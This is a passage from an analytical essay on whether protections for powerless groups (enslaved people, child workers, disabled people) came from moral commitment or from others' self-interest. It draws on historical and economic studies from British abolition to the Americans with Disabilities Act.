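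From 1863 the Union also recruited black soldiers in large numbers. About 179,000 served in its army, roughly a tenth of the total, and about 19,000 more in its navy. Nearly 40,000 of the soldiers died, most from disease. In a draft letter of September 1864, Abraham Lincoln wrote that the Union could not spare the 140,000 or 150,000 black people then serving as soldiers, sailors and labourers. He called this a matter of physical force, not sentiment, and said that the force could be measured like steam power.

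American emancipation therefore fits the leverage view much better than British emancipation. Most enslaved people could withhold their work only when a friendly army was close enough to reach. That leverage depended on the war, and black Americans later lost many of the rights they had gained after it.

### What remains as evidence of commitment

How much revolt weakens abolition as evidence of moral commitment depends on which part of the British record is in question.

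Enslaved people's resistance matters most for the emancipation of 1833, because ministers said openly that they feared another revolt. But fear alone does not explain what Parliament did. The Jamaican revolt caused a little over £1 million of damage, and troops put it down within weeks. Parliament then spent £20 million to end slavery in every Caribbean colony, including those that had been quiet. Haiti had shown that owners could lose everything in a revolt, but a government interested only in keeping its colonies could have paid for many soldiers with the £20 million. Revolt probably did more to bring emancipation forward than to make it happen at all.

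The ban on the slave trade in 1807 is less open to this objection, since no revolt on the scale of Jamaica's came shortly before it. But there is a different self-interested explanation. Leon-Ablan (2026), in *Geopolitics and institutional change*, points out that Britain had captured Caribbean colonies with plenty of undeveloped sugar land. If planters there could keep importing slaves, they would flood the protected British market with sugar and ruin the older colonies. He finds that many members of Parliament with Caribbean ties moved towards abolition between December 1806 and February 1807, and estimates that sugar prices and plantation profits would have been much lower if the trade had continued.

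Kaufmann and Pape overlooked this third-party interest when they concluded that almost nobody in Britain gained. It helps explain why some planters stopped resisting, but not why Parliament was considering abolition in the first place. The Commons voted for the ban by 283 to 16, so it could have passed without many of these converts.

Britain's efforts to stop other countries' slave ships are the part of its antislavery campaign that revolt explains least. Captives bound for Cuba or Brazil had no way to threaten Britain, and a revolt on a Cuban plantation would have hurt one of Britain's competitors. British planters did stand to gain if their rivals ran short of labour, but Parliament kept up the patrols even after 1846, when it showed how little it would do for the planters by removing their advantage in the sugar market. The clearest evidence of commitment to people without leverage therefore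 comes from the suppression of the foreign slave trade, which was one of the cheaper parts of the campaign.

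## Whether children were protected only once their labour lost its value

Young children can do even less than enslaved people to make anyone protect them. Yet in August 1833, the month it abolished colonial slavery, the British Parliament limited how long children could work in textile mills.

The rival explanations differ on whether mill owners had already stopped needing children's labour when Parliament acted. If they had, the law required little sacrifice. If not, either people with power accepted a loss for the children's sake or somebody else stood to gain.

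### The Factory Act of 1833

According to the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle, Parliament had already passed an act in 1819 that set a minimum age of nine and a maximum working day of twelve hours in cotton mills, but the country had no paid inspectors to enforce it. The 1833 act created four inspectors' posts and covered most textile mills. It banned children under nine from working in them. Children aged nine to twelve could work at most nine hours a day and 48 a week, and had to spend two hours a day at school. Those aged thirteen to seventeen could work at most twelve hours a day.

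Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) points out that Parliament exempted silk mills, which relied on children more than any other textile mills, from most of these rules. In this case at least, Parliament limited protection where it would have been most expensive.

The campaign began in Yorkshire in 1830, when Richard Oastler, a land agent, wrote to a Leeds newspaper comparing work in local mills to colonial slavery. Adult mill workers formed committees to demand a ten-hour day for everyone under eighteen. They expected their own hours to fall too, because the mills could not easily run without their young helpers. In 1832 Michael Sadler, a Tory member of Parliament, chaired an inquiry that heard horrifying evidence from workers, although the campaigners had chosen and coached many of the witnesses.

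The government then appointed its own commission, which concluded that children needed protection because, unlike adults, they could not bargain for themselves. It recommended that mills employ children in relays, so that one group could take over when another went home. The mills could then keep running, and adults would work as long as before. Parliament rejected the ten-hour bill and passed the government's version. Adult workers had helped put the issue before Parliament, but the law gave them very little of what they wanted.

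The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that owners of large steam-powered mills supported regulation because it would hurt competitors who used water wheels. Those competitors employed more children and needed long working days to make up for time lost when rivers ran low. This could explain why some manufacturers accepted the act, but not why Oastler and Sadler demanded a much stricter one.

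Reformers outside the working class also led reform elsewhere. The sociologist Elisabeth Anderson (not the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson) argues in *Ideas in action* that historians have wrongly explained Prussia's 1839 law on children in factories because they overlooked what its main advocates wanted. Her later book, *Agents of Reform*, traces the first child labour laws in Europe and the United States to middle-class and elite reformers who saw child labour as a threat to social order. Organised labour became important later in the century, when governments strengthened factory inspection. The early reformers were not simply following adult workers' demands, though fear of disorder is not the same as concern for children.

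### How families, workers and employers could come to want a ban

Economists have offered several explanations for why child labour declines and why people who once depended on it come to oppose it. In *The Economics of Child Labor*, Basu and Van (1998) assume that parents send their children to work only if the family would otherwise be very poor, and that adults can do the work that children do.

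Suppose a town has 100 families, each with one adult and one child, and a child does half as much work as an adult. Parents keep their children at home if the adult earns at least 10 shillings a week. If only the adults work, labour is scarce enough that employers pay them 12 shillings, and no family needs its child's wages. If the children work too, employers have the equivalent of 150 adults, and the adult wage is only 7 shillings. Every family then sends its child to work for another 3s 6d. Either situation can last, because no family can change the going wage by itself.

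A ban would move the town from low wages to high ones. Family income would rise from 10s 6d to 12 shillings, and parents would have no reason to break the law. Even if the government later repealed the ban, the children would stay at home. Employers would bear the cost of the higher wages.

In a poorer town, a ban could hurt the families it was meant to help. If removing the children raised the adult wage only from 7 shillings to 8, each family would lose 2s 6d a week. Basu and Van suggest that Britain may have resembled the poorer town in the early nineteenth century and the first town by the middle of it. By 1900, on this account, adults earned enough that most families would have kept their children at home without a law.

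A law that covers only some employers may also achieve nothing. In the example, it could cover up to two-thirds of the firms without changing anyone's wage, because those firms would hire adults and the others would hire all the children. The British acts had this weakness. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) estimates that textiles employed between a sixth and a quarter of working children aged eight to twelve in 1851.

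Good evidence supports the assumption about parents. Basu and Van note that better-off families seldom send their children to work, even in very poor countries. They also cite Claudia Goldin's finding that in late nineteenth-century Philadelphia, children were less likely to work if their fathers earned more. The assumption about adults is less secure, because some jobs suited small bodies and others required a child to assist an adult.

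If Basu and Van are right, child labour depends on what adults earn as well as on what children can produce. That would fit the evidence in *Childhood and child labour in the British industrial revolution* (Humphries 2012), which uses working men's autobiographies to show that child labour increased in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Humphries interprets the increase as a shift to a new equilibrium.

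In *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (2005), Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti considered who would vote for a ban on child labour. Unskilled adults compete with children for work, so a ban raises their wages, but many also depend on what their own children earn. In the poorer town, a ban would raise a worker's wages by a shilling a week, but a worker with a child at work would lose the child's 3s 6d. They argue that support for a ban grows when new technology makes schooling more rewarding, because parents then have fewer children and keep them in school, and a ban protects these parents from competition with other people's children.

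This is a third-party interest, and it implies that laws will come after many working families have stopped relying on their children's labour. The explanation fits the Factory Act of 1833 poorly, since few mill workers could vote and the act did not shorten adults' working day. It fits later laws better, such as the Ten Hours Act of 1847, which limited the hours of women as well as young people and in practice often shortened the day for men who worked alongside them.

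Employers might also change their minds. In *Das Human-Kapital*, Galor and Moav (2006) argue that as manufacturers invested in more machinery, their profits depended increasingly on workers' skills. A single manufacturer had little reason to pay for a child's schooling, because the child could grow up and work for a competitor. Manufacturers as a class could solve this problem by supporting public schools. As evidence, Galor and Moav cite the votes on England's 1902 education reform, which members of Parliament were more likely to support if industries in their areas needed more skill. These votes are good evidence about secondary schooling in 1902, but they came nearly seventy years too late to explain the first Factory Act that had inspectors.

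### Whether the laws made a difference

If child labour was disappearing anyway, Parliament gave up little by restricting it. Nardinelli made this argument using the reports of factory inspectors, who counted 56,000 children under thirteen in textile mills in 1835 and 33,000 in 1838. Their share of the workforce fell from 15.9% to 7.9%. The inspectors began to enforce the act only after the 1835 count, so the decline looks like a success for the law.

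Nardinelli thinks the law mostly sped up a decline in child labour that had already begun. He estimates that in 1835 children made up about 14% of the workers in steam-powered mills and 21% in water-powered ones, so mills needed fewer children as steam replaced water. Improved spinning machines also reduced the need for them. The law worked like a tax on child labour, and Tuttle notes that weak enforcement and small fines kept that tax low.

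You and Tertzakian doubt that the number of children fell so sharply. They took the names of young workers from the records of two cotton businesses, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt Mills in Derbyshire, and looked for the same children in the 1851 census. The census gave an occupation for only two-thirds of them. When they corrected for this in cotton alone, they estimated that 58,000 children under thirteen worked in textiles in 1851. Applying the correction to all textiles raised the estimate to 72,000.

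At the Strutt Mills, children's share of the workforce rose from 17.9% in 1838 to 22% in 1841, then fell to 11.5% in 1844. The number of children then stayed roughly stable until 1860. These mills used advanced machinery, so new technology did not make children useless. At Quarry Bank, children no longer worked in the rooms with the most mature spinning machines, but they still wound yarn, prepared cotton and helped at other machines.

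Both mills were unusually large, and their records begin too late to show what happened before the act. The census total may include children who worked in textiles outside factories, whom the inspectors did not count. You and Tertzakian's evidence is therefore stronger on whether children's labour was still valuable than on exactly how many children worked.

Other figures suggest that children's labour was still valuable. Tuttle reports an older calculation in which children's share of the cotton workforce rose from 4.6% in 1850 to 10.4% in 1869. Employers are unlikely to have taken on more children if their work had lost its value.

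The number of children employed can also understate how much the law helped them, because it leaves out hours and schooling. From 1844, children aged eight to twelve could usually work no more than six and a half hours a day and had to attend three hours of school. A mill could employ as many children as before, with each working about half the twelve hours a day allowed under the 1819 limit. But the 1844 act also lowered the minimum working age from nine to eight.

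Differences between state laws in the United States allow a better test. The proportion of American children aged ten to fifteen with an occupation fell by more than 75% between 1880 and 1930. Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, used the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910 to test whether minimum ages for factory work contributed to this fall. She compared children just below the minimum age with slightly older ones, before and after the laws took effect, in states with and without them.

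Suppose a state sets a minimum working age of fourteen, and employment then falls by 8 percentage points among thirteen-year-olds and by 6 among fourteen-year-olds. The law might explain the extra 2 points, but if employment also fell by 2 points more among thirteen-year-olds in states without such a law, the law probably had no effect. Moehling found that the age limits had little effect on child labour and contributed little to its long decline.

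Contrary to earlier studies, Russo and Feigenbaum (2020), in *Regulating Child Labor*, found that age limits and compulsory schooling greatly reduced child labour. They used complete census records from 1880 to 1930 instead of samples. The effects were greatest in large cities and among the children of immigrants, and mixed for Black children and rural white children, whom reformers had not explicitly targeted. Enforcement may explain part of the disagreement, because some laws existed for years before officials could apply them. Fagernäs (2012) found that age limits worked better in states that registered births, where parents and employers could less easily lie about a child's age.

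National protection came much later than most state laws. Schuman's *History of child labor in the United States* (2017) reports that many states resisted reform, particularly in the South. The Supreme Court struck down two federal laws, and too few states ratified a constitutional amendment that Congress proposed in 1924. Congress passed a lasting law in 1938, during the Depression, when many adults wanted the jobs that children held. By then few children worked. The economic historian Robert Whaples reports that the share of boys aged ten to fifteen in the labour force fell from 32.5% in 1880 to 6.4% in 1930. About three-quarters of the boys still working in 1930 were in agriculture, which the 1938 law largely exempted.

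Labour laws moderately support the milder form of the leverage view, in which the powerful feel some concern but will not give up much to act on it. In 1833 Parliament protected some British children while their work was still valuable, but it exempted silk mills, let other mills employ children for part of the day, and left most working children outside the law. The American federal law fits the leverage view even better.

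### Protection from parents

Laws against cruelty at home are a better test of commitment to protecting children, because no employer or competing worker had much to gain from them. In 1874 Etta Wheeler, a church worker in New York, learned that a foster mother was beating Mary Ellen Wilson, a girl of about ten. The authorities and charities she approached would not act, so she turned to Henry Bergh, who had founded a society to protect animals. Bergh's lawyer persuaded a judge to remove the girl, and a court sent the foster mother to prison for a year. Within months, Bergh and his allies founded a society to prevent cruelty to children.

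Thomas Agnew, a Liverpool banker, visited the New York society and founded a similar one at home in 1883. Six years later Parliament passed an act allowing courts to punish parents for cruelty and place their children with someone else. Doctors in Manchester had objected to children's night work in mills as early as 1784, 49 years before the Factory Act of 1833. The longer delay suggests that the cost of protection slowed factory reform.

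The comparison is not entirely fair, because by the 1880s Britain was richer, far more men could vote, and factory inspectors had accustomed people to the idea that the state could protect children. There were also obstacles other than money. In 1871 Lord Shaftesbury, who had spent decades campaigning for factory children, thought parents' cruelty was too private a matter for legislation.

Chimney sweeping is harder to explain by cost alone. Master sweeps sent small boys up narrow flues, where some suffocated. Parliament first tried to protect these boys in 1788, and a mechanical brush that could replace them was available from 1803. But householders and insurers worried about dirt, fire and the cost of altering old chimneys, and sweeps ignored the laws. The practice ended only after Parliament made sweeps obtain licences from the police in 1875. Effective protection took 87 years, even though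 little money was at stake compared with the profits of the cotton industry. For much of that time, public concern for the boys must have been too weak to make many householders accept the inconvenience.

Bans on hitting children show how far concern has since spread. In 1979 Sweden became the first country to ban all corporal punishment of children, by a parliamentary vote of 259 to 6. More than sixty countries have followed. British members of Parliament voted to end corporal punishment in state schools in 1986, but only by 231 to 230.

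Parents and teachers gave up some authority and got little in return, so moral commitment is the most natural explanation of the bans on corporal punishment. Some supporters may also have hoped that gentler treatment would produce less violent adults. The bans are good evidence that people care about children for their own sake. But the sacrifice was small, and Sweden's ban carried no penalty of its own, so the bans do not show that people would give up much to protect children.

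### Useless and priceless

*Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985), by the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, examines how Americans' view of children changed between the 1870s and the 1930s. Children stopped earning and became expensive to raise, yet adults came to treat them as more precious. Zelizer describes this as a change from the useful child to the economically worthless but emotionally priceless one.

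Some of her best evidence comes from the damages courts awarded when a child died. In 1896 the parents of a two-year-old boy sued a Georgia railway over his death. They said he had run errands and amused a younger child, services worth about two dollars a month, but the court allowed them only burial expenses because he was too young to earn. In 1979 a New York jury awarded $750,000 to the parents of a three-year-old who had died after treatment at a dental clinic. He had earned nothing either, but the award was not meant to replace lost wages.

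Adoption changed in a similar way. In the nineteenth century, many foster families wanted boys old enough to work, and mothers who could not keep a baby often had to pay someone to take it. By the 1930s, couples who wanted a baby to love were paying $1,000 or more on the black market.

Adults came to value children more as they needed children's wages less, which is awkward for the view that people value only those who are useful to them. Perhaps adults could be sentimental only once they could do without the money. Zelizer thinks the new attitude was more than a by-product of economic change, because reformers used it to attack child labour while many families still relied on children's wages. Her evidence shows that the two changes happened together, but it is less clear which came first. The order could have differed between families, since middle-class parents could give up a child's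 earnings decades before poorer parents could.

Either way, the loss of children's economic value removed one of the main reasons for exploiting them. Many people had other reasons to care about children, so the loss did not make them less protected.

### Where children still work

In June 2025 the International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimated that 138 million children were in child labour in 2024, including 54 million in hazardous work. The total was 246 million in 2000 and 160 million in 2020. About 61% of the children in 2024 worked in agriculture, where inspectors seldom go and many children work for their own families. Every member of the International Labour Organization has ratified its convention against the worst forms of child labour, but many governments do not enforce it, so those children are not yet protected as this report defines the term.

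Rich countries can also loosen their rules. In 2023 Arkansas stopped requiring children under sixteen to get a state work permit, and Iowa let teenagers work longer hours and take some jobs previously closed to them. Florida relaxed its limits on working hours for sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds in 2024, and Indiana removed its limits for the same age group from 2025. This wave of bills began during a labour shortage, and business groups supported many of them.

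This is what the leverage view predicts when the cost of protection rises. The retreat is also limited, since most changes affected teenagers rather than young children and federal limits still applied. Other states, including Illinois and Virginia, increased their penalties for illegal child labour in the same period. The US Department of Labor found 5,792 children in illegal jobs in the 2023 fiscal year, 88% more than in 2019, though more thorough investigation may explain part of the increase.

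### Why children are an unusual case

Children have no leverage of their own, but they have advantages that few other powerless groups share. Every adult was once a child and can remember being small and dependent. Most adults also have children, so a politician who neglects children risks offending an unusually large and powerful group of voters.

Children also grow up. A boy of twelve who worked in a mill in 1833 was 46 when the second Reform Act gave many working men the vote. Governments know that children will become taxpayers, soldiers and voters, and may treat money spent on them as an investment. In that sense, when children leave work for school, they or their parents are postponing the children's economic value rather than giving it up.

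Children who lack one or more of these advantages have often fared worse. Early mill owners took orphans and paupers from workhouses and gave them food and lodging but no wages. Tuttle cites an estimate that such children made up a third of the workers in country mills around 1784. Parliament passed its first factory law for them in 1802, perhaps because public authorities had sent them to the mills, but did little to enforce the law. In the early twentieth century, American laws did less for Black children, most of whose parents lived in Southern states that kept Black people from voting. Many of the children journalists found in dangerous American jobs in 2023 were migrants who had arrived without their parents.

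The prospect of a future economic return gives governments no reason to protect a child who is unlikely ever to work. For much of the period in which governments were moving other children from factories into schools, they excluded many disabled children from those schools.

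## Disabled people: from sterilisation and killing to civil rights

People who cannot work have no labour to withhold, and their care costs money every year. If protection depends on leverage, we would expect governments to abandon them when money is short, and disabled people who can organise, vote or earn a living to gain rights first. If moral commitment alone can protect a group, we would also expect lasting gains for people who will never work or speak for themselves.

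### The argument from cost

In 1911 a science journal offered a large cash prize for the best essay on what "bad racial elements" cost the state and society. According to *Human dignity in the Nazi era*, the winning essay examined what Hamburg spent on keeping supposedly inferior people in institutions.

Germany's defeat in the First World War made such arguments more radical. In *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living*, Binding and Hoche (1920) asked whether some lives had lost all value to the people living them and to society. Karl Binding, a lawyer, contrasted battlefields full of dead young men with asylums where nurses took great care of people whose lives he thought had "negative value". He still opposed letting anyone kill a person who wanted to live.

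Alfred Hoche, a psychiatrist, wrote to German institutions to find out what this care cost. They spent an average of 1,300 marks a year on each person then classed as an "idiot", and he estimated that they housed 20,000 to 30,000 such people, who might live for fifty years. That put the total between 26 and 39 million marks a year. But Hoche proposed killing only those he called "mentally dead", and the institutions put their number at 3,000 to 4,000. Their care would have cost about 4 to 5 million marks a year. Most of the spending he complained of was on people he did not propose to kill, so anyone who accepted his reasoning about money had a motive to kill more people than he proposed.

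Hoche also claimed that the "mentally dead" had no wish to live and could not suffer, and that pity for them was therefore a mistake. In the inequality, this claim sets B, the benefit of protection, to zero, so how much people care makes no difference.

He admitted that the expense had not seemed urgent while Germany was prosperous, but wrote that the country was now like a difficult expedition with no room for weak members. This fits Buchanan and Powell's theory that concern shrinks when people feel threatened. Hohendorf (2016), in *The Extermination of Mentally Ill and Handicapped People Under National Socialist Rule*, also finds that the German debate became more radical as the economy worsened.

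Many doctors, lawyers and politicians disputed the proposal. But in the early 1920s the head of a Protestant home for children with intellectual disabilities in Saxony asked the parents whether they would agree to a painless death for their child if experts found the condition incurable. Of the 162 whose answers Hohendorf reports, 119 said yes. The question was hypothetical, but the answers show that a powerless group cannot always rely on the people closest to it.

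### Sterilisation

Before the First World War, American states began to sterilise people they considered unfit. In *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court (1927) allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the country sometimes asked its best citizens to die for it, so it could ask a smaller sacrifice of those who "already sap the strength of the State".

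Virginia defended sterilisation partly as a way to save money. In its opinion, reprinted in the DNA Learning Center's *Buck vs. Bell Supreme Court Decision*, the Court repeated the legislature's claim that many people in the state's institutions could support themselves outside but would be a menace if they had children. Sterilising them would let the state stop paying for them. Buck had done housework for her foster family for years, and her daughter, whom the state's witnesses had called defective as a baby, later made her school's honour roll. Officials can be wrong when they judge people incapable, and Buck had little power to make them reconsider.

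American states sterilised almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California, according to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*. North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977. The Supreme Court has never overturned its decision in *Buck v. Bell*, as *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* notes.

Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, many of them under pressure, while it was building one of the world's most generous welfare states. Generous welfare did not rule out coercive sterilisation, because a government that promises to support everyone who cannot work has a financial reason to want fewer such people.

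Germany went much further. A law of July 1933 set up tribunals that could order the sterilisation of people with conditions such as schizophrenia, epilepsy and inherited deafness. Weindling's *The Need to Name* gives estimates of 375,000 sterilisations in Germany and 9,500 deaths from the operation.

### Killing people who could not work

In 1939 the Nazi government began secretly killing disabled people. It ordered doctors and midwives to report disabled infants, and staff in special clinics then killed the children with drugs or starved them to death. A second programme, known as T4 after its Berlin address, Tiergartenstrasse 4, killed adults in institutions. Officials sent out registration forms, and doctors who had never met the patients used the answers to decide who would die. Buses took the chosen patients to one of six centres, where staff gassed them with carbon monoxide.

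According to German History in Documents and Images, the form required a detailed description of each patient's work. Hohendorf reports that lack of productive work was the decisive reason for selecting patients. Those who could do only simple tasks, such as weaving mats or gluing bags, were in particular danger, according to *Exclusion of adults* by the Berlin memorial site T4-Denkmal. The planners talked about improving the race, but they selected patients mainly by usefulness, and whether an illness was hereditary made no practical difference. Race mattered too, since institutions had to report every patient who was not "of German or related blood".

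This evidence comes from patients' files, of which about 30,000 survive. Weindling points out that the fullest study sampled only one in ten of them, or about 5% of the victims, and he thinks a complete analysis is long overdue. A sample of about 3,000 files should be enough to detect such a strong pattern if the surviving files resemble the lost ones.

A T4 official calculated that the killings would save more than 885 million Reichsmarks by 1951, according to JewishGen, a Jewish genealogy organisation. T4's central office also dated deaths about two weeks late so that it could keep collecting payments for the patients' care.

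The leverage view correctly predicts who died, but the savings were too small to explain the decision to kill. Over ten years they would have averaged less than 90 million Reichsmarks a year, while Germany was spending more than 50 billion a year on the war. Even slight concern for the patients should have outweighed so small a saving. The planners seem to have felt none, or to have believed, like Hoche, that the patients had no self to be concerned about.

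### Why the gassing stopped in August 1941

The killings soon became an open secret. Families received urns and death certificates with invented causes of death, and relatives and clergy began to protest. In July 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, learned that officials were about to remove patients from a nearby hospital. He reported the plan to the police and the public prosecutor as intended murder, but received no reply. On 3 August he described all this from the pulpit, as the *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon* (1941) records.

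Galen (1941) first argued from principle that patients were not machines or cows to be discarded when they stopped producing, and that unproductive people still had a right to life. He then told his listeners that they were in danger too. If the state could kill unproductive people, it could kill workers who had ruined their health in factories, soldiers who came home disabled, and everyone in the congregation who lived to be old. This second argument appealed to a third-party interest, because it gave healthy people a reason to protect the patients in order to protect themselves.

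The second argument worried the government most. A propaganda official wrote on 12 August that Galen had accused the state of already murdering wounded soldiers. Galen had said only that the principle would allow it, but the official feared that families with men at the front would believe the story. One of his colleagues wanted to hang the bishop. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, replied that the regime would then lose the support of Münster, and perhaps of all Westphalia, for the rest of the war. He preferred to retaliate against the churches afterwards.

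Hitler ordered a halt to the gassings on 24 August. Hohendorf and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program* attribute the order largely to public unrest. The Conversation (2023) instead attributes it to T4 having filled its quota of 70,000 victims, after which most of its staff moved on to the murder of the Jews. T4's own count of people gassed was 70,273, so the quota explanation is plausible.

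But a quota does not explain why T4 kept its organisation and continued to collect registration forms. The propaganda official had also suggested relaxing the secrecy so that the government could defend the programme in public, which he is unlikely to have done if he thought it was about to end. Protest probably determined when the gassing stopped, and filling the quota made it easier for Hitler to give way.

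The killing went on by other means. Clinics continued to kill children, and raised the maximum age. Hospital staff killed adults by overdose or starvation, and the directors of institutions now often chose the victims. T4 doctors also selected about 20,000 concentration camp prisoners for gassing, many of them too ill to work. Pearce, in *Remembering the 'Unwanted' Victims*, puts the total number of patients killed at about 200,000 in Germany and Austria and at least 100,000 elsewhere in occupied Europe. The six gassing centres of the first phase therefore account for about a third of the deaths in Germany and Austria.

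The protest probably saved some lives. T4 killed half or more of the patients in institutions in the regions it reached early, and the halt spared other regions that pace of killing. But the protesters could object only to what they could see. They could stop the buses that took patients away more easily than they could stop a hospital director from cutting rations, and no court or inspector would act for them.

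The patients had no leverage and depended on advocates, who had it only because the government needed Catholic soldiers and their families during the war. The SS also shot or gassed thousands of patients in Poland and the Soviet Union, partly to empty hospitals for its own use. Hitler had no comparable need for the goodwill of people there. Galen's concern also had limits. In September 1941 he endorsed Hitler's war against what he called "Judeo-Bolshevism".

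### Veterans' claims on the state

For political reasons, T4's planners held back from killing disabled war veterans. Governments elsewhere had long treated disabled veterans better than other disabled people, because a state that neglects its wounded soldiers may find it harder to recruit.

The United States shows how far veterans could press their claims. Between 1880 and 1910, the federal government spent more than a quarter of its budget on pensions, mostly for Union veterans of the Civil War and their families, according to the political scientist Theda Skocpol's *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992). At first, the pensions were for soldiers with war injuries and the families of the dead. Congress made them much more generous after the war, when the government no longer needed these men as soldiers but members of Congress badly needed their votes. Confederate veterans with the same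 injuries got nothing from the federal government. The growth of the pensions fits the leverage view well, though gratitude no doubt also played a part.

In 1918 Congress paid to retrain men disabled in the First World War, and two years later it extended vocational training to disabled civilians. The aim was to return people to work, so the programme offered little to anyone officials thought would never hold a job.

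### A law that came before its movement

The main American civil rights law for disabled people began as one sentence in a bill about vocational rehabilitation. That sentence, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, banned discrimination against disabled people in any programme that received federal money, which covered most schools, universities and hospitals.

For *From Good Will to Civil Rights* (1984), the sociologist Richard Scotch interviewed people who had worked on the law. He found that congressional staff had added the sentence late in the drafting and borrowed its wording from the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The staff worried that the government was training disabled people whom employers would then refuse to hire. Disability organisations had barely lobbied for the sentence, and Congress hardly discussed it. President Nixon vetoed two earlier versions of the bill because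 he objected to spending on other programmes.

Hidden leverage is therefore a poor explanation of how Section 504 became law. No movement demanded it, and nobody in Congress seems to have feared what disabled people would do without it. The staff had seen the civil rights movement succeed and applied its principle to disabled people, who in that sense benefited from pressure that black Americans had exerted. But members of Congress did not know what the sentence would cost, so their votes are weak evidence that they were willing to make a sacrifice.

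The cost became clearer when government lawyers drafted detailed rules. Universities might have to move classes to accessible rooms, and hospitals might have to provide sign-language interpreters. The law could not work properly without these rules, but successive secretaries of health, education and welfare put off signing them for more than three years.

By then there was a movement to defend the law. In April 1977 disabled people occupied the department's offices in several cities. In San Francisco more than a hundred stayed for over three weeks, some of them without the equipment or attendants they normally relied on. Judith Heumann, who had used a wheelchair since catching polio as a small child, helped lead the occupation. The Black Panthers brought hot meals, and the mayor sent mattresses. Joseph Califano, the secretary, signed the rules on 28 April.

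The protesters had little economic power. Their leverage came from occupying a government building when officials did not want television viewers to see police dragging people out of wheelchairs. As with the slave revolts, pressure worked better because the public already had some sympathy. Scotch's account suggests that sympathy was enough to get a vague promise into law, but that disabled people had to organise before the government would carry it out.

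### Selling the Americans with Disabilities Act

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 extended the ban on discrimination to private employers, shops, restaurants and public transport. Disabled people campaigned for it, and in March 1990 dozens of them left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the Capitol. The final version passed the House by 377 to 28 and the Senate by 91 to 6.

Supporters of the Americans with Disabilities Act promised that it would save money. In the act, Congress attributed "billions of dollars in unnecessary expenses resulting from dependency and nonproductivity" to discrimination. When President George H. W. Bush signed it, he said that the country was spending almost $200 billion a year to keep disabled people dependent. The legal scholar Samuel Bagenstos argues in *The Americans with Disabilities Act as Welfare Reform* (2003) that the promise of savings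 was central to the act's appeal to both parties.

If savings were the main motive, the act should have lost support when the savings failed to appear. In *Consequences of Employment Protection?* (2001), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist tested the act's effect on employment. The act makes it risky to refuse to hire a disabled applicant, which should increase employment, but it also makes employing disabled people more expensive. Suppose a worker would bring a firm $500 a year more than her wage, but adapting her job would cost $700 a year and the risk of a legal dispute if the firm later dismissed her would add an expected $300 a year. Hiring her would lose the firm $500 a year. If the expected legal cost of rejecting her is only $100, the firm has a reason to turn her down.

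Acemoglu and Angrist used national survey data to compare disabled and non-disabled people before and after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect in 1992. They found that employment fell among disabled men of all working ages and disabled women under 40. The fall was larger in medium-sized firms than in small ones, which the act partly exempted, and larger in states where more people filed complaints under the act. These patterns make it less likely that something unrelated to the act caused the whole decline.

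Other economists disagreed. John Bound and Timothy Waidmann attributed much of the fall to the growth of disability benefits. Douglas Kruse and Lisa Schur showed that employment fell under some definitions of disability and rose under others. Christine Jolls and J. J. Prescott compared states that already had similar laws with states that did not. They found that the duty to adapt jobs reduced employment at first, but that the act probably did not cause the longer decline.

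Hardly any researchers found the large employment gains that supporters had promised. In 2024, 22.7% of disabled Americans aged 16 or over had a job, compared with 65.5% of those without a disability. The gap is partly due to age, since about half of disabled people are 65 or older.

Yet in 2008 Congress strengthened the act by widening its definition of disability, which the Supreme Court had narrowed in several cases. The change met little opposition, which is hard to explain if legislators wanted only to save on welfare. But by then disabled people and their families were a large, organised group of voters, and businesses had helped negotiate the new wording, so moral commitment may not have been the only motive.

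### People who depended on others to speak for them

Most people with severe intellectual disabilities could not organise a sit-in or benefit much from a law about jobs. In the 1960s nearly 200,000 Americans with intellectual disabilities lived in large state institutions. One of these, Willowbrook, on Staten Island in New York, had room for about 4,000 people and at one point held more than 6,000. Many residents had no clothes and nothing to do, and researchers infected some of the children with hepatitis to study the disease.

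Senator Robert Kennedy visited Willowbrook in 1965 and called it a snake pit, but little changed. The institution later dismissed a doctor who had encouraged parents to organise, and in January 1972 he let the television reporter Geraldo Rivera in with a camera crew. Parents and civil liberties lawyers then sued the state. In 1975 New York agreed to improve conditions and move most residents to small homes in the community, and Willowbrook closed in 1987. Public outrage alone had not achieved this in 1965, but the later campaigners also had a court that could keep checking whether the state kept its promises.

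Parents had meanwhile gone to court over education. Pennsylvania let its schools exclude children who had not reached a mental age of five. The Pennsylvania Association for Retarded Children, a parents' group, sued in 1971. Its expert witnesses testified that every child could benefit from teaching, that most could become self-sufficient, and that the rest could learn to do some things for themselves. The state agreed to educate them all. In 1972, in *Mills v. Board of Education*, a federal judge in Washington ruled that a lack of money did not excuse the city from educating disabled children, who should not bear more than their share of any shortage.

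In 1975 Congress gave disabled children throughout the country a right to a free and appropriate public education. It had found that a million of them were getting no public schooling. The Senate passed the law by 87 to 7 and the House by 404 to 7. President Gerald Ford signed it but warned that it promised more than the government could deliver. For each disabled child, the law let the federal government contribute up to 40% of the average cost of educating a pupil, but Congress has never come close to providing that much. States and school districts bear most of the cost.

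The law is hard to explain only as an investment, because it also covers children whose education nobody could expect to profit from. Most disabled children have fairly mild disabilities and will work, so teaching them may save money later. But Timothy W., a boy in Rochester, New Hampshire, had profound disabilities. His school district refused to teach him because it believed he could not learn anything, and he had no leverage over it. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that the law covered every disabled child, and that a child did not have to prove he could benefit. Congress has revised the law several times since then without excluding children like him.

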